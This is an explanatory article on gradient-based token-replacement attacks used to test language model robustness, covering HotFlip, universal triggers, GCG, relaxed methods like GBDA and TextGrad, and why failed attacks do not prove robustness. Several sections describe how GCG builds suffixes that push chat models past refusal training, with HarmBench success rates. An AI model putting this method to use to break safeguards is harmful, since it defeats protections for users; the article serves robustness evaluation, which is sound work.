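# Gradient-based token-replacement attacks as a test of language model robustness

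## What a token-replacement attack tests

A token-replacement attack searches for text that makes a language model fail. It starts from an ordinary input and swaps some of its tokens (the words, parts of words or characters that the model processes as units) for others. It stops when the model gives a wrong or unwanted output, or when the search reaches a set limit. A gradient-based attack uses the model's gradients to choose the swaps. This requires access to the model's weights, so it is a white-box attack. Researchers use these attacks to measure a model's robustness and to check whether a proposed defence works.

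Testing a model on randomly damaged text is simpler than searching for failures, but it misses rare ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A search directed toward failures can find one that random testing would almost never find.

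### One changed letter

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacks a classifier that sorts news stories into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One test sentence reports that the South African township of Soweto is marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism", and the classifier gives World a probability of 57%. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P makes the classifier give Science/Technology a probability of 95%, though hardly any reader would change the story's category because of that typo.

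This classifier processes text one character at a time, so each token is a character, and the vocabulary is the list of characters it can take as input. The model first represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for that token and a 0 everywhere else. It uses this vector to look up the token's embedding, a list of 25 learned numbers. The rest of the model does ordinary arithmetic on the embeddings to produce one probability per category.

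The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. When the model gives World, the right answer, a probability of 57%, the loss is about 0.56. After the swap, World has a probability of at most 5%, so the loss is at least 3.0. The gradient is the list of derivatives of this loss with respect to the input's entries. It measures how fast the loss would rise if each entry changed slightly. But a swap replaces a whole letter, such as "d" with "P", with no steps in between, so the gradient can only estimate its effect on the loss.

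### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

The attack in the Soweto example needed only to produce some label other than World. Such an attack is untargeted, and it raises the loss on the true answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the output in advance and lowers the loss on that output. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives an example from translation. The model translates the English sentence "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly into German, but when "102°F" replaces "100°F", the German output reads 22°C, the token the attack was meant to introduce.

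With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. With more, the choice between them affects the score, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. Carlini and colleagues mention malware detection, where defenders care about malicious programs passing as benign and may have no interest in the opposite mistake.

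Attacks on models that write text rather than pick a label can also be untargeted or targeted. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an untargeted attack that makes a passage as improbable as possible to the model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use a targeted attack on chat models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which raises the probability that the answer begins with a fixed, compliant phrase.

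### Editing a text, or adding to it

When an attack edits an existing text, a change in the model's prediction is an error only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change a sentiment classifier's prediction. Their character edits mostly preserved the correct answer for human readers, as annotators' median accuracy on the news stories was 87.49% before the edits and 85.71% after.

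Other attacks leave the original text unchanged and add a block of tokens that the search can choose freely. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that would work in front of any input. After excluding words that express sentiment, they found three words that cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word reduced it to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. They used the same three words for every review, so a search that chose words for each review separately would have done at least as well. GCG adds its block as a suffix to the prompt.

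Replacing five tokens inside a sentence and adding five free tokens beside it are different tests, even though both change five tokens. The replacements must preserve the meaning of the text, a constraint that doesn't apply to the free tokens. However, adding free tokens leaves every original word in the model's input.

### Where the attacks come from

The idea of altering an input to fool a model is older than neural language models. In 2004 and 2005, researchers studied how spammers could get past linear spam filters, for instance by padding a message with innocent words. From 2013 on, work on image classifiers showed that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Gradients suited images because pixel brightness can change by small amounts. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018, applied gradients to text, which is discrete.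 Universal triggers followed in 2019. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, which takes gradients in the same way as HotFlip, and used it to attack chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Both methods are still in use. In 2026, Chan and colleagues ran a HotFlip-style attack on six small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, and Ehghaghi and colleagues included GCG as one of three attacks in a comparison of ten models.

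### The texts within reach

To say what an attack measures, one first has to fix which texts count. Take an input $x$ and a position budget $r$, the largest number of positions that may change. The permitted texts are

$$B_r(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_0 \le r\},$$

where $\|x'-x\|_0$ is the number of positions at which the two texts differ. Mathematicians call that count the L0 distance, and the set an L0 ball. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, use the same definition with one restriction: each position has its own list of acceptable replacement words.

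The set grows quickly with the number of replacements, $r$. A text of 30 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 1.5 million neighbours at one replacement, about a trillion at two and some $4 \times 10^{28}$ at five. Short word lists reduce these numbers, but the set can still be very large. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight similar words per position but let every word of a film review change, and the median review still had $10^{31}$ versions. For a fixed $r$, the number of texts grows only polynomially with length, as Yang and colleagues note, so one can check every text when $r$ is one or two and the word lists are short. But the number grows exponentially with $r$, so exhaustive checking soon becomes infeasible as $r$ increases.

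Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model handles correctly under every permitted change. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$, and a model $f$,

$$\mathrm{RA}_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in B_r(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i].$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Its minimum over the set is 1 only if the model is right on every text in the set, so a single error among $10^{28}$ texts makes the minimum 0 for that input. The formula then averages these minimums over all inputs.

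A model's worst-case behaviour can be far from its typical behaviour, as Yang and colleagues found when they tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on film reviews. Their search made it misclassify more than 89.7% of the reviews, changing 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90% of the neighbourhoods they sampled, a random choice among the permitted substitutions left the verdict correct with a probability above 0.9. Most reviews had failing texts close by, but these were a small share of the nearby texts. A model can thus have low robust accuracy and still handle ordinary noise well, so an attack is a poor guide to how often typos will cause problems for users.

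Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack reached its goal within its budget. Papers differ in which inputs they count. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right and an attack overturns 720 of those. The success rate is 80% if only the texts the classifier originally got right are counted, and 82% if all the texts are counted and the 100 original errors are treated as successes. Accuracy under attack is 18% in both cases.

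### What a success proves and a failure does not

A successful attack produces a text that the model gets wrong. Anyone with the model can confirm this by running the text once and counting the replacements. This proves that a failing text exists within $r$ replacements of the original input.

A failed attack doesn't show that the model is robust, because it has tried only some of the permitted texts. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that a stronger attack might still find a failure. Showing that none exists requires either checking every permitted text or giving a mathematical proof that covers them all.

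The formula for robust accuracy gives the same result in one line. Whatever text $A(x)$ an attack returns, it belongs to $B_r(x)$, and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. Hence

$$\mathrm{RA}_r \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i)) = y_i].$$

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the attack's success rate is a lower bound on the share of inputs that have a failing text nearby. These bounds hold for any attack, but they are looser when the attack is weak.

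An attack-based estimate can only overstate a model's robustness, and testing more inputs does not correct this. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with estimates of ordinary test error, which may be too high or too low in a finite sample but are right on average. The overstatement can be very large. One defence of an image classifier had 75% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation, and Uesato and colleagues brought it down to 0% with a stronger attack.

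Results from Jia and colleagues show how much uncertainty an attack on text can leave about a model's robustness. They attacked two sentiment classifiers with a search that did not use gradients, and also computed how many inputs they could prove safe. One classifier scored 75.0% under attack, with 74.2% proved safe, so its robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The other scored 35.2% with only 0.3% proved safe, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. The attack score alone doesn't show how far it is from the robust accuracy.

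An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on the share of inputs that have a failing text nearby, which makes it hard to compare models. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, changed part of a small summarising model so that its internal features could only rise or fall together, and tested it with HotFlip at up to five replacements per text. They counted an attack as a success if the summary's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, fell by more than 10%. The attack succeeded on about 69% of inputs for the ordinary model and about 19% for the altered one. The altered model may well have fewer failing texts, but it may also have about as many in places where HotFlip does not find them, so even a gap this large does not establish which model has fewer.

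### The parts of a budget

A success rate means little without the budget behind it, which has five parts.

The positions an attack may change and the tokens it may insert determine which texts it can produce. Ebrahimi and colleagues let their attack change up to 10% of a news story's characters, provided that no change produced a word in the vocabulary. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. For whole-word changes in film reviews, they required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. Under those rules, one or two replacements made the model fail on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but the rules about permitted tokens surely explain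 much of the difference.

The remaining parts are the number of steps, candidates per step and restarts, which determine how much of the set the attack searches without changing the set itself. More steps or candidates can tighten the bound on robust accuracy, while more positions or a wider choice of tokens change the robust accuracy being bounded. Some designs mix the two. Chan and colleagues set the number of positions as a share of the text and pick the positions at random before computing any gradient. Their search then tries 50 candidate tokens at each chosen position and none at the other positions, so it covers only a small part of the L0 ball that its position budget suggests.

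The GCG runs of Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. Each suffix has 20 positions. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to pick 256 candidate tokens for every position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. It then samples 128 of these swaps, measures their true loss, and keeps one. The runs last at most ten steps, so they change at most 10 of the 20 positions, whatever the nominal position budget, and measure the loss of at most 1,280 suffixes. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows about $10^{89}$ suffixes.

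Restarts repeat the search from a different starting point. Cooper and colleagues used three restarts, with 50 iterations, in a separate search for universal triggers. One success proves that a failing text exists, so an evaluator who wants the tightest bound counts an input as broken if any restart broke it. Averaging over random seeds, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do with ten, instead estimates how well a single run will do on average.

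## How the gradient chooses a replacement

For the 30-token text in the earlier example, measuring the effect of every possible single-token replacement would take about 1.5 million runs of the model. HotFlip estimates all of these effects from one run and one gradient computation. GCG starts from the same estimate. Another family of attacks uses the gradient to adjust a weighted blend of tokens and later turns the blend back into text.

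### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose token $a$ stands at position $i$, and $b$ is a candidate to replace it. Their embeddings are $e_a$ and $e_b$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, so that $g$ has one derivative for each entry of the embedding. If the embedding moves by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by about $\delta \cdot g$. This is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Replacing $a$ by $b$ moves the embedding by $e_b - e_a$, and putting this in place of $\delta$ gives

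$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g.$$

This is a first-order approximation because it uses the slope of the loss at the current text and ignores how the slope changes between the original token's embedding and the replacement's. It can be wrong because the two embeddings may be far apart.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A flip from $a$ to $b$ takes 1 away from the entry for $a$ and adds 1 to the entry for $b$, so the estimated change is

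$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

The two versions agree because the embedding is the sum of all the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the one-hot entries, so the derivative for $b$'s entry is $e_b \cdot g$. In the Soweto example, the derivative describes an input with slightly less "d" and slightly more "P" at the same position. No text corresponds to this mixture, but the model can still compute with the blended embedding.

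Because $g$ depends on the current text and not on $b$, the attack needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, however many candidates there are. The forward pass runs the model on the text and produces the loss. The backward pass works back through the same arithmetic and produces $g$ for every position at once. Scoring each candidate then takes only a dot product. Wallace and colleagues, who used the embedding form in their search for universal triggers, note that scoring the whole vocabulary at one position takes $|V|$ dot products, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. For all the models they considered, this took less computation than a single forward pass.

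### Four candidates

Real embeddings have tens to thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let the current token's embedding be $(0,0)$ and the gradient $(2,1)$.

| Candidate | Embedding | Dot product with the gradient | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 | 2 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 | 1.5 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 | −1 |
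| D | (3, −1) | 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 | 5 |

An untargeted attack would choose D. With the same numbers, a targeted attack would choose C, the only candidate with a negative estimate.

D scores highest mainly because it is far from the current token. Per unit of distance, the estimated loss rises by about 2.1 toward B, 2 toward A and only 1.6 toward D. But D is more than three times as far away as A, and the formula assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole distance.

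The current token's embedding made no difference here because it was zero. If it were $(1,1)$, with the same gradient, every estimate would drop by 3 and the candidates would stay in the same order. A method that only ranks tokens within one position can therefore skip subtracting the current embedding. HotFlip needs the subtraction because it looks for the best swap anywhere in the text, and replacing a token that already contributes a lot to the loss leaves less to gain.

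HotFlip also inserts and deletes characters, treating each edit as a sequence of flips. Inserting a letter after the "p" of "party" pushes the other four letters one place to the right, so five places change and the estimate is the sum of five differences. An insertion early in a long word changes many places, so its raw score is hard to compare with that of a single flip. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divided each score by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the vector that describes $N$ flips. For the insertion in "party", this is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

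The same formula works for any loss with a gradient, including losses that have little to do with fooling a classifier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to text that somebody might use without permission to train a second model, the "student". The loss is the student's error on test data after training. The method picks the position and token with the largest estimated increase in that loss, makes the swap and repeats.

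### More than one replacement

The simplest way to make several replacements is a greedy search. It makes the best replacement, computes a new gradient on the changed text, and repeats until it has made $r$ replacements. It needs a new gradient each time because each replacement changes what the model computes from the other tokens. A replacement that looked useful at the start may do nothing after another has been made.

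Greedy search can miss a better pair of flips because it keeps only the top flip at each step. Suppose flip P has an estimate of 3 and flip Q an estimate of 2.5, and the best next flip adds 0.5 after P but 2 after Q. Greedy search takes P and ends with a total of 3.5, although starting with Q would have given 4.5. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping $b$ partly edited texts instead of one, where $b$ is the beam width. At each step, it computes a gradient for each text, scores the possible extensions, and keeps the best $b$. A width of two would be enough to find the better pair in this example.

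Ebrahimi and colleagues score a sequence of flips by adding up the estimates along the way. For three flips $c_1, c_2, c_3$, starting from the text $x_0$,

$$\text{score}(c_1,c_2,c_3) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_0)}{\partial c_1} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_1)}{\partial c_2} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_2)}{\partial c_3},$$

where $x_1$ is the text after the first flip and $x_2$ the text after the first two. Each term comes from a fresh gradient, but the total is still a sum of estimates, and errors in the early terms stay in it.

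This beam search takes $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the true loss of every possible flip in the same search would take $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text. For a story of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and 20 flips, the gradient-based search takes roughly 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while measuring every flip would take roughly 2.8 million forward passes. A backward pass takes more computation than a forward pass, but not nearly enough to offset this difference.

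Even the compute-intensive version searches only some of the possible combinations of replacements. It evaluates each single step exactly but keeps only $b$ texts after each one, so it can miss a combination whose parts look weak on their own.

### The 2018 news experiment

The main test of HotFlip used AG's News, a collection of 120,000 training stories and 7,600 test stories, divided equally among four categories. The classifier, also used in the Soweto example, builds a vector for each word from its characters and feeds the word vectors in order to a recurrent network. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a tenth of the test stories with a beam width of 10.

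When success meant causing any error with a confidence of at least 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, within a limit of 10%. About 80% of the edits were flips, and among the rest, deletions were twice as common as insertions.

Greedy search did worse than beam search, especially when only high-confidence errors counted, so some of HotFlip's success rate of more than 90% comes from the beam rather than the gradient estimate. Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran an attack without gradients, which tried random character changes and queried the classifier to see their effect. It succeeded much less often. That attack was also greedy, so comparing it with greedy HotFlip is the fairer way to judge what the gradient adds.

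### Shortlisting by gradient, choosing by loss

The original HotFlip ranks edits only by their estimated effect on the loss. Most later attacks use these estimates to make a shortlist, then run the model on the shortlisted texts and choose by the true loss. This takes more forward passes, but a bad estimate only wastes a place on the shortlist.

Wallace and colleagues already worked this way in 2019. Because a universal trigger has to work on many inputs, they averaged the gradient over a batch and used it to pick the top few tokens for each trigger position. They then ran a beam search over the positions from left to right, scoring each version of the trigger by its true loss on the batch.

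Chan and colleagues use a simpler method in their 2026 experiments. At each randomly chosen position, they measure the true loss for the 50 tokens with the highest estimates and compare it with the loss for the original token. They make a replacement only if it raises the loss, so the loss never falls during the attack, and fewer tokens may change than positions were chosen. In a text of 128 tokens with a rate of 30%, they search 38 positions and measure the loss for up to 1,900 candidates.

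GCG applies the idea to its suffix. The loss it lowers is the negative log-probability of the target phrase. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* sets out a loop with four steps:

1. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. For each position, the attack lists the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
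3. It draws $B$ random swaps, each time choosing a position at random and then a token at random from that position's list.
4. It measures the true loss of the $B$ resulting suffixes, and the one with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The usual settings are a suffix of 20 tokens, $k = 256$, $B = 512$ and 500 steps. At each step, the attack measures about a tenth of the 5,120 listed swaps. Over a full run it measures 256,000 candidates, 200 times the limit in the ten-step runs of Ehghaghi and colleagues.

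At any given step, GCG has only about a one-in-ten chance of sampling the swap with the best gradient estimate, which HotFlip would always make. GCG uses the gradient to rule tokens out. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, a list of 256 excludes more than 99% of the tokens at each position. Unlike the procedure of Chan and colleagues, the published GCG loop never compares the best sampled candidate with the current suffix. If every sampled swap raises the loss, the attack takes the one that raises it least, which may help it escape a suffix that no single swap improves.

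An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differs from GCG only in that it picks a single position in advance at each step and tries candidates only there, whereas GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reports that GCG does much better for the same number of loss measurements per step. So two attacks that use the same gradient, vocabulary and amount of computation can have quite different success rates, which makes it hard to treat a success rate as a property of the model.

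The same loop can attack models other than chat models. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, run it on classifiers that sort spam from ordinary email or judge whether a film review is positive. They append 10 replaceable tokens to each text and run a separate search for each one to lower the loss on the label they want the classifier to give.

The gradient only proposes candidates, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a rough estimate is enough for this. The experiment replaced GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from internal values available partway through a forward pass, and kept the rest of the loop unchanged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a chat model should refuse, GCG succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B on 49.4% of requests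 with the exact gradient and 50.9% with the predicted one. Against Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 17.2% and 19.4%. These differences are well within the margin of error.

The same substitution greatly weakened another kind of attack that Ciosek and colleagues tested, which never chooses tokens but moves the embeddings, within a limit, in the direction the gradient indicates. A ten-step attack of this kind on Qwen2.5-3B fell from 72.1% with exact gradients to 18.7% with predicted ones. Every gradient error in such an attack directly affects the input, and the errors can build up from step to step. GCG filters out most of them by measuring the true loss.

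There is not enough evidence to conclude that the gradient hardly matters to GCG. Ciosek and colleagues used completely random suffixes, chosen without any search, as a baseline. These succeeded on 5.9% of the requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B. The researchers did not run the more informative comparison, which would draw candidates at random but still choose among them by true loss. Their results show that shortlisting by gradient and measuring the true loss together beat random text by a wide margin, but not how much of that margin comes from the shortlist.

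### Blending tokens and rounding

HotFlip and GCG change one token at a time and keep the input as real text at every step. The alternative is to relax the problem by allowing the inputs between tokens that are already needed to define the derivative. Each position then has non-negative weights over the vocabulary that add up to 1, and its embedding is the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. A one-hot vector is the special case in which one token has all the weight. Because the weights can change by small amounts, ordinary gradient methods can adjust every position in the same step.

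In the example with four candidates, each starts with a weight of 0.25, and the gradient with respect to the blended embedding is again $(2,1)$. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's weight is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient, so the derivatives are the scores from before: 2, 1.5, −1 and 5. A step of size 0.1 in the direction of higher loss changes the weights to 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.75. These add up to 1.75, so the attack projects them onto the nearest weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Subtracting 0.2 from each and setting the negative result for C to zero gives 0.25 for A, 0.20 for B, 0 for C and 0.55 for D.

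The blended embedding is now $(2, -0.45)$, which matches no token, so the attack must round to get a text, for instance by taking the token with the largest weight. That token is D, at $(3,-1)$, where the loss may be quite different from the loss at the blend. The main difficulty for relaxed attacks is keeping the blends close enough to real tokens that the rounded text works as well.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, a method that handles this with randomness. GBDA stores a table of numbers with one row per position and one column per vocabulary item, and a softmax function turns each row into probabilities. During the search, GBDA adds random noise before applying the softmax. A temperature setting controls how even the resulting blend of tokens is, and when it is near zero, almost all the weight falls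 on one token. The search therefore optimises a distribution of texts rather than a single text. When it ends, the attack draws real texts from the distribution and runs the model on each until one is misclassified or it reaches a maximum number of draws. This check is necessary because the relaxed loss is an approximation, and some texts fail to fool the model even when that loss is low.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) adds a second projection to the step-and-project procedure in the example. This projection pushes each position's weights toward a few tokens. In one run, only about ten of roughly 65,000 tokens still had any weight at each position. After every step, the attack rounds each position to the token with the largest weight, measures the true loss of the resulting text, and saves the best text so far.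 It sometimes went many steps without finding a better one. Geisler and colleagues conclude that effective real texts seem much harder to find than effective blends.

Neither of these methods has a built-in limit on how many positions change. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) adds one by relaxing the choice of positions as well. Each position gets a number between 0 and 1 for whether to change it, and the sum of these numbers can't exceed the number of changes allowed. A second set of weights determines the replacement token, chosen from candidates that a language model rates as plausible in that position. At each step, TextGrad treats both sets of numbers as probabilities, samples 20 discrete texts from them, and averages the gradients from those texts, so rounding happens during the search as well as at the end.

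Relaxation is also used outside robustness tests. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses softmax weights to find the input that produced a given output, because exhaustive search is impractical for inputs longer than one token when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens.

Hou and colleagues compared the two families of attack on BERT, with changes to at most 25% of a text. On sentences from film reviews, HotFlip succeeded on 56.1% of the inputs, GBDA on 85.7% and TextGrad on 93.5%. As a control, they ran a greedy search that used no gradient and chose from the same candidate tokens as TextGrad, and it succeeded on 87.8%. Most of the gap between HotFlip and TextGrad on this task probably comes from the candidates HotFlip could choose from, and TextGrad's relaxation-based search accounts for about six points. On AG's News the search seems to matter more, with success rates of 49.3% for HotFlip,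 60.4% for the greedy control and 74.5% for TextGrad.

GBDA's results on AG's News differ a good deal between the two papers. Guo and colleagues report that it cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, overturning about 97% of the correct answers. Hou and colleagues report a success rate of 70.3%. They capped the share of words that could change, while Guo and colleagues set no cap and only penalised texts that became less fluent or drifted in meaning. The cap may well explain much of the gap, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

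## Why a failed search does not show that no attack exists

When an attack fails on an input, either none of the changes it is allowed to make would cause the model to fail, or one would and the search missed it. The attack's output looks the same in both cases. Most misses come from the shortcuts that make the search feasible. It estimates losses from a gradient, changes one token at a time, starts from a single text, or works with blends of tokens that match no real token. A defence can cause more misses by making the gradients uninformative, deliberately or by accident (gradient masking), but misses also occur on models with no defence.

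### A long jump judged by the slope at its start

The first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line between the two embeddings, but real losses curve. Suppose that in the earlier example with four candidates, the true change in loss is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = g \cdot \delta - 0.6\,|\delta|^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in embedding and $|\delta|^2$ is its squared length. The second term is negligible for tiny moves, which is why the gradient doesn't reveal it, but it grows with the square of the distance.

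| Candidate | Squared distance | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| C | 2 | −1 | −2.2 |
| D | 10 | 5 | −1 |

An untargeted attack that relies on the estimate picks D, which lowers the loss by 1 and makes the model more likely to give the right answer. Replacing the token with A would have raised the loss by 1.4. The gradient is correct, since the loss does rise at first in the direction of D. The loss peaks about 40% of the way there, returns to its starting value at five-sixths of the way, and then keeps falling. No token lies at the peak, so the attack has to move all the way to D.

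Measuring true losses fixes this case, because an attack with a shortlist of two would measure D and A and choose A. Longer shortlists also help in practice. Chan and colleagues report that their attack raised GPT-2's loss to 8.91 with one shortlisted candidate and to 11.65 with 100. But the shortlist has to contain a good token. If the vocabulary had 300 tokens placed like D, they would fill a list of 256, and the attack would never measure A, however many candidates it drew from the list.

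*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that a model handles abnormally, attributes errors in gradient-guided search to this problem of distance and considers only tokens near the current one. In the example, a maximum distance of 1 leaves A and B, which the estimates rank correctly. However, the restricted search cannot reach a distant token in a single step, even if that token causes a failure.

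How much the error matters seems to vary a lot. In a conference poster on HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the gradient-based search with one that measures exact losses. The gradient-based search needed about one more character flip, on average, to fool the classifier. One extra flip matters little when the attack may change 20 characters of a 200-character story, but it could decide the result of a test that allows only one or two. The exact search also builds up its edits in stages, so the comparison can't reveal combinations of edits that both searches miss.

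Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found that the gradient estimate was much noisier in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They were looking for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature, not for failures, but GCG searches in the same way for either goal. They took prompts from earlier runs on 50 features, drew 64 new candidates for each from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates, and recorded which raised the activation. High-ranked tokens were hardly more likely to raise it than low-ranked ones, though the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain because a few of their tokens helped a great deal.

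When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from tokens with better gradient ranks. The gradient therefore helped to separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but did little to order the best 1,024. Cardoso and colleagues also drew candidates from the tokens that the model predicted as likely. Some of the improvements found this way had very poor gradient ranks, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which a gradient shortlist would rarely include. The figures may be better for an ordinary attack, because the activation of an internal feature, which may respond to only a handful of tokens, could well be harder to estimate than the loss on an output.

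### Replacements that only work together

Even a perfect estimate for each single replacement can miss a failure that takes two. Suppose two replacements move the embeddings at their positions by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Adding the separate estimates gives $g_1 \cdot \delta_1 + g_2 \cdot \delta_2$. A second-order approximation adds a curvature term for each replacement and also a joint term,

$$\delta_1^{\top} H_{12}\, \delta_2,$$

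where $H_{12}$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope at one position changes as the embedding at the other moves. The joint term is zero unless both tokens change, so an attack can't learn it by measuring single replacements, however exactly it measures them.

Such interactions are common in language. In "a very good film", changing "very" to "not" makes the description unfavourable, and so does changing "good" to "bad". Making both changes gives "a not bad film", which is favourable again.

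An attack that replaces one token at a time and accepts only replacements that raise the loss can miss two replacements that work only together. Suppose the model fails when the loss exceeds 2. The loss is 1.0 on the original text, 0.9 with only the third token replaced, 0.8 with only the seventh replaced, and 3.0 with both replaced. Replacing both tokens makes the model fail, but the attack doesn't find this text because it rejects each replacement on its own.

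Ebrahimi and colleagues added a beam search to HotFlip to find edits that work well together. To find the pair in this example, the beam search would have to keep a text with only one of the two edits, and both such texts look worse than the original. For the 30-token text used earlier, it would keep perhaps ten of about 1.5 million possible single replacements. The search is much more likely to find a pair if one of the edits raises the loss a little on its own.

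*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) offers some evidence that optimised texts depend on combinations of this kind. It studies garbled prompts, found by optimisation, that affect a model in much the same way as an ordinary prompt. An experiment replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for an unknown token and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The changes were generally larger for the garbled prompts than for the ordinary ones, even though many tokens in the garbled prompts look irrelevant.

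This result suggests that the tokens depend on one another, but a token could also matter a great deal by itself. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that removes tokens in pairs. If the tokens work mostly in combination, a suffix with 15 of its 20 tokens right might do little better than a random one, and the loss would then give almost no guidance until the search is nearly finished.

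### Where the search stops, and where it began

A search that accepts only improvements stops when no single permitted replacement improves the text, even if two replacements together would produce a far better one. Such a text is a local minimum of the loss, or a local maximum in an untargeted attack, which tries to raise the loss.

When GCG's loss stops falling, this usually shows only that the sampled candidates stopped helping, not that the search has reached a local minimum. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single-token replacements, and checking them all would take two and a half times as many loss evaluations as a full GCG run with the usual settings. Checking every pair of replacements would take about 195 billion evaluations.

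The result also depends on the starting text and on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 features, chosen with an emphasis on those that were hard for it. For each feature, they ran it three times from a prompt generated by a language model and three times from a prompt of random tokens. GCG samples its candidates at random, so runs from the same starting prompt can give different results. The median spread in the final activation was 0.20, where 1 is the strongest activation recorded for that feature on a large body of ordinary text. The generated prompt led to a better result than the random one in 62% of the comparisons, so using it alone would have given the worse result more than a third of the time.

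Differences like these can determine whether an attack succeeds in a robustness test. Suppose a model fails on some text close to the input, and each run of the attack has a 20% chance of finding such a text. A single run misses 80% of the time, while ten independent runs all miss about 11% of the time. But if none of the usual starting points leads to a failing text, more restarts will miss it too.

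A different algorithm may do better than another restart. Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients and builds a prompt from tokens the model rates as likely. GCG reached the higher activation on 56.4% of 486 features, but the two methods tended to fail on different features. GCG did better in the model's early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the late ones. ADAPT, which combines a beam search with gradient-guided swaps, did better than GCG on 70.4% of the features, so GCG had missed a better prompt for many of them.

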